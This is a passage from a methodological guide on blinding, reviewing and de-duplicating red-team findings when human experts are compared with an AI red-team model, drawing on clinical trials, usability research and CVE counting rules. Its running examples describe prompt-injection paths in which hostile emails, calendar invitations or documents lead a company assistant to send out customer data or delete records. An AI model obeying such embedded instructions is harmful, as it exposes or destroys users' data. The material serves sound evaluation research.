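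The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for the most experienced group but still large, from 82% to about 45%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested more directly how the timing of AI output affects experts' judgments. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI tool, either seeing its output from the start or recording a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first therefore protects independence without necessarily improving accuracy. Seeing the tool's output early may be preferable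 when only the best diagnosis matters, but measuring how many failures experts and a model each find requires the experts' own answers.

Neither experiment involved red teaming, and the radiologists had a fixed set of images to judge. An expert who searches freely for failure paths might be influenced more, because the model's list would also suggest where to look. The expert might instead be influenced less, because a list of twenty failures doesn't answer a particular question. The 80% and 20% figures can't be assumed to hold for red teaming, but the effect is large enough that organisers have good reason to collect the experts' lists before showing them the model's.

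The same risk arises later, when reviewers see the severity rating an assessor gave their own finding. A red-team model that labels everything "critical" could pull the reviewers' ratings upwards. Reviewers can still use the assessor's rating as evidence, as long as they record their own before seeing it.

### How the blinding works

Source blinding addresses reviewers' expectations about people and machines, which are a separate problem from anchoring. Clinical trials show how much expectations can affect a verdict. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Most of these outcomes required subjective judgement, as the validity of a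 red-team finding often does. In red teaming, the bias could favour either human or AI findings, since some reviewers distrust AI output and others are impressed by it.

Each expert first searches alone, then sends a finished list to the coordinator, who locks it. The coordinator can do this simply by publishing a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The people running the red-team model lock its complete output at the same time. Otherwise they could read the experts' lists and quietly drop the model's weakest reports.

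The coordinator then removes the names and rewrites every finding in one format. A human expert might have written, "Got the bot to cough up customer records with a dodgy email, flaky but real." The red-team model might have produced a page of formal prose about the same attack. Once rewritten, both reports list the starting condition, the steps and the outcome in short plain sentences, and state that three of 20 attempts succeeded.

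Next, the coordinator shuffles the findings into a different random order for each reviewer. Without shuffling, tiredness or a gradual change in standards could affect one side's findings more than the other's. One random order shared by all reviewers would fix that, but the same findings would come last for everyone.

Each reviewer works alone and records, for each finding, a verdict on validity, ratings of severity and likelihood, and a short reason. Reviewers also guess where each finding came from. The coordinator reveals the sources only after locking all the verdicts and guesses.

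Each role needs to see different things:

| Role | What to hide | What the person or model must see |
|---|---|---|
| Expert searching for failures | The red-team model's findings and other experts' lists | The target, its documentation, the validity criterion and the report form |
| Red-team model | The experts' findings | The same target, documentation and criterion |
| Coordinator | Nothing, so the coordinator gives no verdicts | All the reports, with their sources |
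| Reviewer | The source, other reviewers' verdicts, and the assessor's severity rating until the reviewer has given one | The request, the target's full behaviour, the logs, the system version and the criterion |
| Matcher | The source | The steps and outcome of each finding, and the matching rule |
| Adjudicator | The source | The evidence and the point in dispute |
| Analyst who counts the results | Which code name stands for which assessor | The locked verdicts, under code names |

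The analyst's row comes from some clinical trials, in which statisticians know the groups only as "group X" and "group Y" until they have finished the main analysis. An analyst who knows which group is the red-team model may be tempted to treat borderline cases in a way that makes the result more interesting.

#### How rewriting can change a finding

A coordinator who edits a report can improve or damage it without meaning to. Suppose the red-team model writes that the assistant "sent" the customer records, but the log contains only a draft waiting for approval. If the coordinator changes "sent" to "drafted", the reviewers will judge a more accurate report than the model produced. If the coordinator shortens an expert's "sent after the second email" to "sent", the report loses a step that a reviewer would need to reproduce the finding.

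The safest way to rewrite a report for blinding is to change only its language and keep every claim, including the false ones. If the report omits something, that field stays blank. Reviewers get the raw logs with only names and other details that identify the source removed. Each expert can check the new version of their own findings before reviewers see it. A red-team model's reports need the same check, which a second person with no stake in the result can do by comparing the two versions.

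A language model could do the rewriting faster and in a uniform style. It might also fill gaps with plausible details that aren't in the original, which would make it more important to compare the two versions.

Organisers can measure the damage done by rewriting findings as well as try to prevent it. They can give the same random sample of findings to two separate groups of reviewers, one reading the originals and the other the rewritten versions. Some verdicts will differ simply because different people are judging, so organisers also need to compare two groups who read the same version to see how much of the difference comes from the rewriting.

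### Leaks and ways to check for them

Rewriting removes much of what gives a source away, such as vocabulary, sentence length and headings. Without rewriting, an experienced reader of AI prose would probably recognise the model's reports. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, showed 300 articles to five people who often used language models. The majority vote of the five misclassified only one article, even though some of the AI-written ones had been paraphrased to disguise them. Simple paraphrasing is therefore not a reliable disguise, although detection may be harder for red-team findings, which are shorter and more technical than articles.

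The evidence can also suggest that a finding came from a machine, for example through a log of 400 attempts in ten minutes or a familiar kind of error like ARTEMIS's mistaken claim of a login. The coordinator can replace clock times with step numbers if timing has nothing to do with the failure. The coordinator can also withhold the number of attempts until the reviewer has judged validity, since it matters only for likelihood. But the coordinator has to leave the mistaken login in the evidence, because the reviewer's job is to catch it.

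The number of findings from each side can also reveal their source. If reviewers know that the red-team model submitted 200 findings and the experts submitted 20, they can guess "model" for every finding and be right about 91% of the time. Reviewers don't need those totals, and the coordinator can draw a sample with equal numbers from each side when the lists are very uneven.

#### Planted invalid findings

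The coordinator can test whether reviewers are checking the evidence by adding some findings known to be false. A good planted finding looks like the others until someone reads the log. For example, it could copy path A up to the last step, where the log shows that the outgoing filter stopped the message. Reviewers should know that the set contains planted findings, but not which ones or how many. The coordinator removes them before anyone counts the results.

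Plants can also be used to estimate *f*, the share of invalid findings that a reviewer wrongly accepts. If *f* differed between two assessors, it would distort a comparison of them, as it did for the two systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. Half the plants could therefore imitate typical human mistakes and the other half typical mistakes by the red-team model. Reviewers who caught the human mistakes but missed the model's would inflate the model's count.

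A few planted invalid findings provide only weak evidence of how well a reviewer judges. A reviewer who accepts a quarter of all invalid findings still has about a 6% chance of rejecting all ten plants. Plants also test reviewers only on mistakes that the coordinator thought of. The coordinator also needs to plant some valid findings, drawn from an earlier exercise in which engineers confirmed the failure. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects everything would appear perfect.

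#### Guessing the source

Reviewers' guesses about the source of each finding show whether the blinding worked. *Assessment of Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Bang, Ni and Davis, 2004) proposes an index for trials that ask patients whether they received the drug or the placebo, and the same index can be used for findings. For each source, it is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of answers, including "don't know". The index is 1 if every answer is a correct guess, −1 if every answer is a wrong guess, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equal in number.

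Suppose a reviewer guesses the source of 40 findings:

| True source | Guessed "model" | Guessed "expert" | Don't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team model (20 findings) | 12 | 4 | 4 | (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4 |
| Human experts (20 findings) | 11 | 5 | 4 | (5 − 11)/20 = −0.3 |

The reviewer also guessed "model" for 11 of the 20 human findings, so the 0.4 seems to reflect a habit of guessing "model" rather than a leak. If the second row had been 4, 12 and 4, the index would have been 0.4 for both sources, and the reviewer would have had some ability to tell them apart. Calculating the index separately for each source distinguishes these two cases.

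When a row has only 20 findings, the index is also imprecise. An index of 0.4 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.75. Pooling several reviewers' guesses gives more data, but guesses about the same finding are not independent, so the interval narrows less than it would with the same number of independent guesses.

A high index doesn't prove that the source leaked. Reviewers who think models make more mistakes may guess "model" because they have already rejected the finding. When the model really does make more mistakes, those guesses will often be right. Patients in drug trials reason the same way when they recover and conclude they had the drug. CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, dropped its request for tests of blinding in 2010, partly because of doubts about whether such tests are valid.

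Red-team organisers can get round this in a way that trials usually can't, by asking a separate group to guess the sources from the rewritten reports alone, without judging the findings. They can also calculate the index for accepted findings only, where suspicion of a bad report has less influence. If people can still tell the sources apart, the coordinator needs to disguise the reports further.

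### When reviewers need the context

Experts may object, with some reason, that blinding removes information they would normally use and that judging a report without knowing its author is artificial. If a log is incomplete, a claim from someone who has spent ten years securing email systems deserves more weight than the same claim from a beginner. A reviewer who knows that a red-team model often mistakes a redirect for a successful login also knows which line to check. A coordinator blinds too much by removing context that has nothing to do with the source, such as the starting permissions or the tools connected to the target.

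Reviewers can see the context later without losing the blinded result. After they lock their first verdicts, the coordinator reveals the sources and the original reports, and the reviewers go through the findings again. They record the second verdict in a separate column, with a reason for any change, and leave the first verdict as it was.

Suppose the reviewers accept 12 of the experts' 20 findings and 12 of the model's 20 in the blinded pass. In the second pass they accept 13 from the experts and 9 from the model. Their reasons for changing their decisions matter more than the totals. One reviewer may have corrected an error, rejecting a finding because the original report showed a failed step that the coordinator had left out. Another may have written only that "these models make things up", which is the prejudice that blinding was supposed to keep out.

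The blinded verdicts are the better basis for comparing the assessors. A developer deciding what to fix may reasonably prefer the unblinded verdicts from the second pass, because they use everything the reviewers know. Neither pass helps much when a finding includes too little evidence to judge without trusting the assessor who wrote it. In that case, the coordinator can send the assessor a question without revealing the assessor's identity to the reviewers, or someone can try to reproduce the failure.

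## Deciding whether two findings are the same

After reviewers accept a set of findings, a matcher works out how many different failures those findings describe. The most direct research on this step comes from usability evaluation.

### The evaluator effect

Specialists who examine the same interface tend to report different problems, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators separately analysed video recordings of the same four test sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% appeared on just one.

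Evaluators were less likely to miss severe problems. According to a shorter report on the same data, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John's *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), 41% of the severe problems appeared on all four evaluators' lists and 22% on only one. But when each evaluator picked the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93, no problem was picked by all four.

More experienced evaluators also differ. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 usability professionals watched recorded test sessions. Nine watched moderated sessions, and each reported on average 33% of the problems their group found. The other ten watched unmoderated sessions and averaged 32%. For problems that at least one person rated critical or serious, the averages were 50% and 40% respectively.

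Some of this disagreement may come from how the findings were matched. If two evaluators describe the same fault in different words and the matcher treats the descriptions as separate findings, the results will show two problems, each found by only one person. The same could happen with an expert's note about a "dodgy email" and a red-team model's formal account of the same attack.

### Any-two agreement

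Any-two agreement measures how much assessors' lists of findings overlap. For each pair of assessors, the analyst divides the number of findings both reported by the number of different findings at least one of them reported, then averages the results over all pairs. For two lists *L*₁ and *L*₂, the fraction is |*L*₁ ∩ *L*₂| / |*L*₁ ∪ *L*₂|.

Take three assessors whose findings, after matching, have the numbers 1 to 10:

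- Assessor 1 reported 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.
- Assessor 2 reported 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.
- Assessor 3 reported 1, 4, 9 and 10.

Assessors 1 and 2 share three of their nine findings. Assessors 1 and 3 share two of eight, and so do assessors 2 and 3. Any-two agreement is the mean of 3/9, 2/8 and 2/8, or about 0.28.

The calculation doesn't require the number of failures that everyone missed, so it suits free search. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* credits the measure to Hertzum and Jacobsen, who first considered kappa but found that it didn't work for this kind of data. Sauro explains the faults of simpler measures in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* The number of unique problems tends to rise with the number of evaluators. The average share of all known problems that each evaluator found is too high when there are few evaluators. One evaluator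 always scores 100%, and two average 50% even if their lists have nothing in common.

Any-two agreement can be misleadingly low when lists differ greatly in length. If a red-team model reports 200 failures and an expert reports 20, their agreement can't exceed 10%, even if the model found everything the expert did.

Across eleven early studies of three common evaluation methods, average agreement ranged from 5% to 65%. Sauro later collected 33 results, which ranged from 4% to 75% with a median of 27%. The lowest came from four teams that tested a desktop calendar and found 162 problems, only one of which all four reported. The median was 59% for the nine results where evaluators watched the same users, so much of the disagreement elsewhere probably came from differences in tasks, users and methods.

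Sauro found only one study that defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem. He seems to have missed at least one other, Capra's dissertation, which states its rule and appears in his own table. Readers of most of these studies still can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the evaluators and how much came from the matcher.

A few matching decisions can change any-two agreement noticeably. A second matcher might decide that findings 3 and 7 in the three lists above are the same failure, and that findings 2 and 8 are also duplicates. Assessors 1 and 2 would then share five findings out of seven, and any-two agreement would rise from 28% to 40%.

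### When matchers disagree

In 2008 two Danish researchers published two experiments on matching itself. In one of them, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, gave 52 novice evaluators the same set of problem descriptions. The descriptions came from three studies in which users had said their thoughts aloud while working. Each novice matched them using one of four techniques:

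- grouping problems that had similar solutions;
- grouping them while setting priorities for the application's owner;
- applying a model by Lavery and colleagues, taken from their work on structured problem reports;
- applying the User Action Framework, a scheme for classifying usability problems.

The techniques differed in how many problems the novices grouped or left as unique, and in which descriptions they grouped together. The novices also reported paying attention to different things depending on the technique. A study comparing two evaluation methods could therefore reach a different result by changing only how it matched problems.

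In the other experiment, fifty novices ran usability tests and then compared the resulting problems, individually and in teams. Ten experts in human–computer interaction independently analysed the same problems. Hornbæk and Frøkjær found about 40% agreement between evaluators. The evaluator effect was similar in size whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching, but the three groups fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that matching is a key factor in the evaluator effect.

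Two matchers can agree on the amount of overlap but disagree about where it is. In the company assistant example, a hostile email makes the assistant send out customer data in path A, a hostile calendar invitation does the same in path B, and a hostile email makes it delete records in path C. Suppose an expert reports only A, while a red-team model reports B and C. A matcher who goes by outcome will pair A with B, and one who goes by entry point will pair A with C. Both will report one shared failure out of two, or 50% agreement between the expert and the model. Organisers therefore need to compare the matchers' pairings as well as their totals, which would be identical here.

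Having matchers work together does not reliably improve their agreement. In Hornbæk and Frøkjær's experiment, matching in teams after individual matching appeared to improve agreement, and the evaluators were more satisfied with the result. But *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined* (2020), in which 45 novices merged four problem lists either alone or with a partner, found no significant difference between the two arrangements. Matchers, like reviewers, should record their decisions before they discuss them.

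### Whether a correct matching exists

Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest treating matching as an activity that helps people make sense of problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* (2010) goes further and lists the assumption that usability problems are real among seven dogmas of the field.

This works well for developers who want to understand a list of failures. Engineers who group paths A, B and C by the repairs they are responsible for do not need to agree on a total.

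The rule for matching findings can change which assessor is credited with more distinct failures. Suppose the expert reports paths A and C, and the red-team model reports A, B and a further path, D, in which a hostile shared document makes the assistant send out customer data. If findings that share a way in count as one, the expert has one finding and the model has three. If findings that share an outcome count as one, the expert has two and the model has one.

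Hornbæk and Frøkjær are probably right that no grouping of these paths is correct in itself, but a matcher can still misapply the rule the organisers have chosen. Whether two attacks both sent customer data outside the company is a matter of fact, and the organisers can usually check it in the logs. They should choose the rule according to what the count is for, before they see the lists. They can also count under two or three rules. A lead that appears under all of them doesn't depend on which one is used. If a lead appears under only one, the organisers should report it as a claim about that kind of failure.

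### Five matching rules

The table applies five possible rules to paths A, B and C.

| Two findings match if they have the same… | Groups | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| starting point | A with C; B alone | 2 |
| outcome | A with B; C alone | 2 |
| failed safeguard | A, B and C together | 1 |
| full path | each path alone | 3 |
| fix | depends on the fix | 1 to 3 |

Every rule here needs a definition. "Starting point" in the table means the kind of item that carries the attack into the company, an email or an invitation. If it meant the attacker's access instead, all three paths might start with an outsider who can message an employee, and the count would fall to one. "Failed safeguard" means the assistant's ability to tell its owner's instructions from other text it reads. An assessor who named the email filter instead would separate B from the other two.

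The full-path rule merges the fewest findings, which helps engineers who want to rerun every attack after a repair, but it also rewards an assessor who reports the same attack many times with small changes. The outcome rule merges too much. It would treat a weakness in the assistant and a stolen administrator's password as one finding if both exposed the customer database, although repairing one would not fix the other.

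Matching findings by their fixes handles this more sensibly, and at least two usability studies have done so. Capra (2006), in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, counted two problems as the same if fixing either one would also fix the other. She took this criterion from CUE-4, an earlier comparison of usability teams.

Under Capra's rule, two findings are the same only if a repair for either one would also remove the other. If one assessor reports that "the assistant obeys instructions in anything it reads" and another reports that "the assistant obeys instructions in calendar invitations", repairing the broad problem would also remove the narrow one. But blocking hostile invitations would not stop the assistant from obeying instructions in emails and documents, so the rule counts the reports as different findings. This avoids treating a special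 case as the whole problem, but gives the assessors no credit for what their reports share. A partial overlap score can give them that credit.

A failure path usually has several possible fixes, and the choice of fix changes which findings are grouped together. Filtering email stops A and C, restricting outgoing transfers stops A and B, and teaching the assistant to ignore instructions in incoming material would stop all three if it worked. A patch that blocked only the exact wording of each attack would leave three separate findings, while switching the assistant off would put every finding in one group. The rule therefore needs to specify which fix counts, for instance the narrowest change that would stop the attack even after the attacker reworded it. An outside red team may not know the system well enough to identify that fix, in which case the developer's engineers can describe the likely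 fixes without seeing who reported what.

### How software security counts vulnerabilities

Software security has a written rule of this kind. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program catalogues publicly known security weaknesses and gives each one an identifier. Many organisations assign these identifiers, including software suppliers, research groups and bug bounty firms, so they need a common way to decide whether two reports should get one identifier or two.

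The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, tell assigners to consider whether vulnerabilities are "Independently Fixable". Conditions that depend on each other count as one vulnerability. In the rules' example, a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, occurs only after a number has grown too large for its storage space, so the two errors get one identifier.

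Under this approach, A, B and C could be one vulnerability if a single repair would stop the assistant following instructions in both emails and invitations. If separate software handled email and the calendar, and each needed its own repair, B would get its own identifier.

The rules also include defaults for unclear cases. An assigner who can't tell whether two issues can be fixed independently should give them one identifier, but one who can't tell whether two products share the same vulnerable code should assign separate identifiers. A red-team study can likewise set a default for each kind of doubt, as long as it does so in advance.

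Another provision covers products that become vulnerable through their use of someone else's product. Each insecure use gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the other product; otherwise, they all share one. AI red teams could apply this rule to two companies that connect the same language model to their email. If the model is safe with restricted permissions, each company that failed to restrict them has its own finding. If no known arrangement is safe, the finding belongs to the model, and reporting it once per company would inflate the count.

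The CVE rules also advise against counting every way past an "inherently imperfect" detector as a vulnerability, unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. Without this limit, a red-team model could reword path A's email 400 times and submit each version that got past the filter as a new finding.

However, CVE counts weaknesses that need fixing, and a red-team study may want to count harms. If one repair would stop both A and C, a CVE-style count would not show that the attacker could steal records as well as delete them. Assigners must also still use judgement. The CVE rules list the interpretation of "Independently Fixable" among the matters left to their discretion, recommend that they consult others about unusual cases, and let them merge or split identifiers later.

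The CVE Program once used the type of vulnerability to decide how many identifiers to assign. Its *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed using whether each vulnerability could be fixed independently instead.

### Matching through a list of categories

Counting by type, which treats findings in the same category as the same, is still tempting because it is quick. A matcher with 70 findings would need 2,415 comparisons to check every pair, but only 70 decisions to put each finding in a category.

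Many findings fit more than one category, though. Suppose the organisers use the categories "data leak" and "prompt injection" and tell the matcher to choose the first that applies. If "prompt injection" is listed first, A, B and C all go into it and count as one finding. If "data leak" is listed first, A and B go into it, C goes into "prompt injection", and the count is two.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much this order can matter. The paper concerns errors in mathematics, not red teaming. Twelve language models answered maths problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records, of which 1,546 were failures. Another model call, to a fixed "inspector", read each answer and quoted any evidence it found for particular kinds of failure. Two kinds matter most here:

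- In "compositional collapse", the model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it.
- In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that spreads.

Half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always both collapse and drift. A simple program tested the categories in a fixed order and assigned each failure to the first one that matched. When it tested for collapse first, collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. When Beesetty put drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across the six orders that could affect the result, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

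The 2,316 records came from only eight underlying problem structures, so these percentages may not carry over to attack paths. The same effect would still occur wherever findings fit several categories and the matcher may choose only one. Organisers can avoid it by recording every category that applies. If they need a single label, they can repeat the count with the categories in other orders and report the range, which takes little extra work because nobody has to read the findings again.

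Beesetty also found that the wording of a category's definition can matter more than who applies it. Native speakers of the eleven languages judged whether failed answers showed collapse, and a second group of native speakers judged the same answers without seeing the first group's verdicts or the category's name. The two groups agreed on 83.5% of the 121 answers where both gave a definite verdict, but each agreed with the inspector on only about half.

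Beesetty then gave the inspector's underlying model the same instructions as the people, word for word. The model agreed with the second group on 82.1% of the 106 answers where everyone gave a definite verdict. The original instructions had used a broader definition, with no worked example and no way to answer "unclear". People may have agreed with each other partly because they learned the same narrow reading from their shared example. This is useful for a matching rule, which everyone should apply in the same way, and the same instructions can be given to a person or an automated matcher.

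### A matching procedure

Two matchers should work separately, using the same written rule and a few solved examples, such as whether A and B match. The organisers need to settle these examples before the search, for the same reason that they settle borderline cases of validity.

The coordinator pools the accepted findings from all assessors in the rewritten format, removes their sources and shuffles them separately for each matcher. Pooling lets the matchers catch duplicates within one assessor's list as well as between lists. Removing the sources hides whether a match would make the red-team model look original or repetitive. A matcher who knew the sources could make the model appear to have discovered more by counting its findings as different from the experts' whenever the wording differed.

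In Capra's study, three graduate students matched problem descriptions from 44 evaluators to a master list, without knowing which evaluators were professionals and which were students. They first worked alone. Capra kept every match that at least two of the three had made, and decided herself which of the matches made by only one to keep. The evaluators' reports covered a ten-minute recording, and creating the list and matching the reports to it took about 170 hours in all.

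The form has to let one report match several failures. In Capra's study, only 151 of the 373 descriptions covered a single problem that the same evaluator had not described elsewhere. The others combined several problems or repeated one. If an expert's report covers both stolen and deleted records, a matcher who can select only one failure for it will have to ignore either the theft or the deletion. The organisers can make such reports less common by limiting each one to a single way in and a single outcome, but some will probably get through.

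For each possible match, the matcher answers "same", "different" or "cannot tell" and explains the answer in a sentence that refers to the rule. An adjudicator can check a reason such as "Both let an outsider read customer data, and the same limit on outgoing transfers would stop both", but not one such as "Very similar attacks".

Reasons can also expose faults in the material. One of Beesetty's maths problems depended on a man's 702 puppies having spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted this detail. Across the 32 answers to the two versions of this problem in those languages, the inspector found collapse in 27, while the two groups of native speakers found it in 4 and 8. One reviewer noted that the text never mentioned spots, so the model had solved the problem it was given. A matcher's note could similarly show that two findings look different only because the coordinator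 left a step out of one.

Reviewers can use "cannot tell" when a report lacks a fact the rule depends on, such as which safeguard failed. The instructions should include an example of when to use it, because offering the option may not be enough. Beesetty's first group of reviewers could answer "not sure" but never did in 179 judgements, whereas the second group chose "unclear" for 21 of 142. It is not known whether the people or the instructions caused the difference.

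If a matcher answers "cannot tell", the coordinator can first ask the assessor for the missing fact. If the answer is still "cannot tell", the study should report the number of different failures as a range. Suppose the assessors have 70 accepted findings, both matchers identify the same 18 pairs of duplicates, and no finding belongs to more than one pair. That leaves 52 different failures. If both matchers answer "cannot tell" for five more pairs among the unpaired findings, the study should report between 47 and 52 different failures.

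## Scoring failure paths that partly overlap

A matcher who can answer only "same" or "different" cannot record that paths A and B share three of their four steps. An overlap score expresses how much the paths share as a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The score depends on how the matcher writes down the paths and which formula they use.

In the calculations below, each step of the three attacks on the company's assistant has a short label. Path A is (email, obey, query, send), path B is (invitation, obey, query, send), and path C is (email, obey, delete).

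### How two paths can overlap

- Shared beginning: A and C both start with a hostile email that the assistant obeys, then lead to different harms.
- Shared end: A and B get in by different routes, then continue in the same way.
- Shared middle: B and C have only the assistant's obedience in common.
- One path inside another: if a filter blocks the outgoing message, the attack stops after the database query. The shorter path (email, obey, query) lies wholly inside A.
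- Same outcome by another mechanism: an intruder with a stolen administrator's password downloads the customer database. The company suffers the same harm as in A, but none of the earlier steps is the same.

A middle step shared by several failure paths is often the best place for a repair. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes an AI agent that tests computer networks and links its findings into a graph. Ten separate findings form a small number of paths, and two steps lie on more of those paths than any others. Securing those two steps blocks more paths than fixing any single point of entry.

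A red team that looks for variety will often find different routes to the same outcome. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes test cases for AI agents. In one case, an agent leaks a password because its user asks for it, and in another, a malicious website tricks the agent into leaking it. For each agent and type of risk, the system wrote five test cases for each of six harmful outcomes. On average, those 30 cases contained 28.4 different sequences of tool calls (the individual actions an agent takes, such as searching emails or posting a message), so even cases with the same outcome usually took different paths.

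### Three ways to write down a path

The simplest way to represent a failure path is as a set of steps, which ignores their order. Suppose an employee asks the assistant for customer records, and the assistant then reads a hostile email telling it to forward what it just looked up. The steps are (query, email, obey, send). As a set, this attack is identical to A. But a rule that cut off database access after the assistant read outside mail would stop A but not this attack.

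An ordered sequence keeps that difference, but it also keeps differences that don't matter. Two assessors who take the same two preparatory steps in opposite orders will have different sequences for the same attack. Neither a set nor a sequence shows which steps the attack needed. If one assessor sends a friendly email before the hostile one, the extra step stays in the path and lowers its overlap with the other assessors' paths, even if the attack works without it.

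Reliability engineers deal with unnecessary steps through fault-tree analysis, which Bell Labs introduced in the early 1960s to study a ballistic missile. A fault tree is a diagram that shows how small failures combine to make a whole system fail. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, define a cut set as a set of components whose failures together make the system fail. The set is minimal if no part of it would be enough on its own. In their example, a computer has three memory units and can survive the loss of one. The system fails if all three fail while the computer is in use, but that set is not minimal because any two failures would be enough. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) calls a minimal cut set the "smallest" set of events that causes the failure, although one system can have several minimal sets of different sizes.

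The minimal set for path A has four conditions: the assistant reads outside email, obeys instructions in it, can query the database and can send messages out. An assessor can test the set by removing one condition at a time and repeating the attack. The friendly first email does not belong in the set if the attack works without it.

Minimal sets are especially useful when two conditions cause a failure only together. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot whose language model receives five retrieved documents along with the user's question and wrongly plays down a treatment for long COVID. Its answer contradicts the clinical evidence whenever documents D2 and D4 are both present, but neither is enough alone. One assessor might blame D2 and another D4, and each could show that removing their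 document corrects the answer. Their lists of causes don't overlap, but they have found the same failure, whose minimal set is {D2, D4}.

In a second illustration, a red team writes 50 documents containing hidden instructions, and only the combination of D8 and D44 gets past the defence. A program finds this pair with at most 78 calls to the model by testing the documents in groups, then splitting the groups that matter. Testing every pair would take 1,225 calls. Rorseth and colleagues present both cases as scenarios, not experimental results.

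In a standard fault tree, a system that has failed stays failed when more components break. A language model, however, might return to the right answer when it receives another document, so Rorseth and colleagues accept a set of documents as a cause only if the failure occurs in every combination that includes that set. Their experiments also show how easily people can misjudge which documents are necessary. Each question was supposed to require two particular documents, but commercial models often answered correctly without having both. Sometimes the models seemed to rely on what they had learned in training, and sometimes a supposedly irrelevant document contained the answer.

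Minimal sets leave out the order of events and everything that went right. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes accident sequences in which one system fails and another works, and the combination determines how bad the outcome is. If the company's monitoring detected the theft in path A within a minute, the minimal set would not include that. Recording the full sequence is safest, because a matcher can derive the set of steps from it, and can derive a minimal set with some further testing, but can't recover the sequence from either set.

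### Three overlap scores

The Jaccard score for paths *X* and *Y* is the number of steps they share divided by the number of distinct steps in the two paths combined, or |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|. Any-two agreement applies the same fraction to lists of findings. A and B share three of five distinct steps, A and C share two of five, and B and C share one of six.

Containment divides the number of shared steps by the length of the shorter path: |*X* ∩ *Y*| / min(|*X*|, |*Y*|). It suits cases where one assessor has reported only part of an attack. The blocked version of A, (email, obey, query), has a Jaccard score of 0.75 with A but a containment of 1. However, a one-step report of "the assistant obeys hostile text" also has a containment of 1 with all three paths, so vague reports score highly unless the organisers set a minimum length.

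To make the score depend on the order of steps, the matcher can find the longest series of steps that occurs in the same order in both paths, allowing gaps, and divide its length by the number of steps in the longer path.

| Pair | Jaccard | Containment | Order-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| A and C | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| B and C | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
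| A and its reordered version | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Only the order-sensitive score separates A from the attack in which the database query comes first.

The choice can matter a good deal in practice. In *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids*, Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to propose attack paths through a small simulated power grid, from its communication routers to its electrical equipment. They compared these paths with reference paths built by other methods. The best similarity was 65% when they compared the points along each path and 48% when they compared complete attack sequences. Because these are the best results, the gap between them may not be typical. The stricter score can also be too harsh here, because one of the reference methods chose its steps partly at random, so a model's path could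 differ from that reference and still be a good attack.

All of these scores depend on assessors dividing their paths into steps the same way. If B's assessor had written "steals the data" instead of separate query and send steps, B would have three steps and share only one with A. Their Jaccard score would fall from 0.60 to 0.17, even though the attack would be the same. Matchers therefore have to rewrite the paths at the agreed level of detail before comparing them.

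Software can calculate a Jaccard score from the text instead of the steps, by cutting the text into short overlapping strings of characters. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, used this method on its own bank of 200 harmful questions. Of the 19,900 possible pairs, 155 scored at least 0.50. At a threshold of 0.80, 38 questions were redundant, which left 162 effectively different ones. A confidence interval that treated all 200 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. The method catches near-copies like these well, but it would miss two reports that describe the same attack in different words.

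### Thresholds, groups and weights

To turn scores into a count of findings, organisers need a threshold above which two paths match. With a Jaccard threshold of 0.4, A matches both B and C, but B does not match C. A match therefore can't mean that two paths are the same finding, because B and C would then have to match too.

The number of findings then depends on how the matcher forms groups. If a path can join a group by matching any one member, all three paths become one finding. In a long chain, this method can group paths that share no steps. If a path must match every member, A joins its closest match, B, and C stays separate, which gives two findings.

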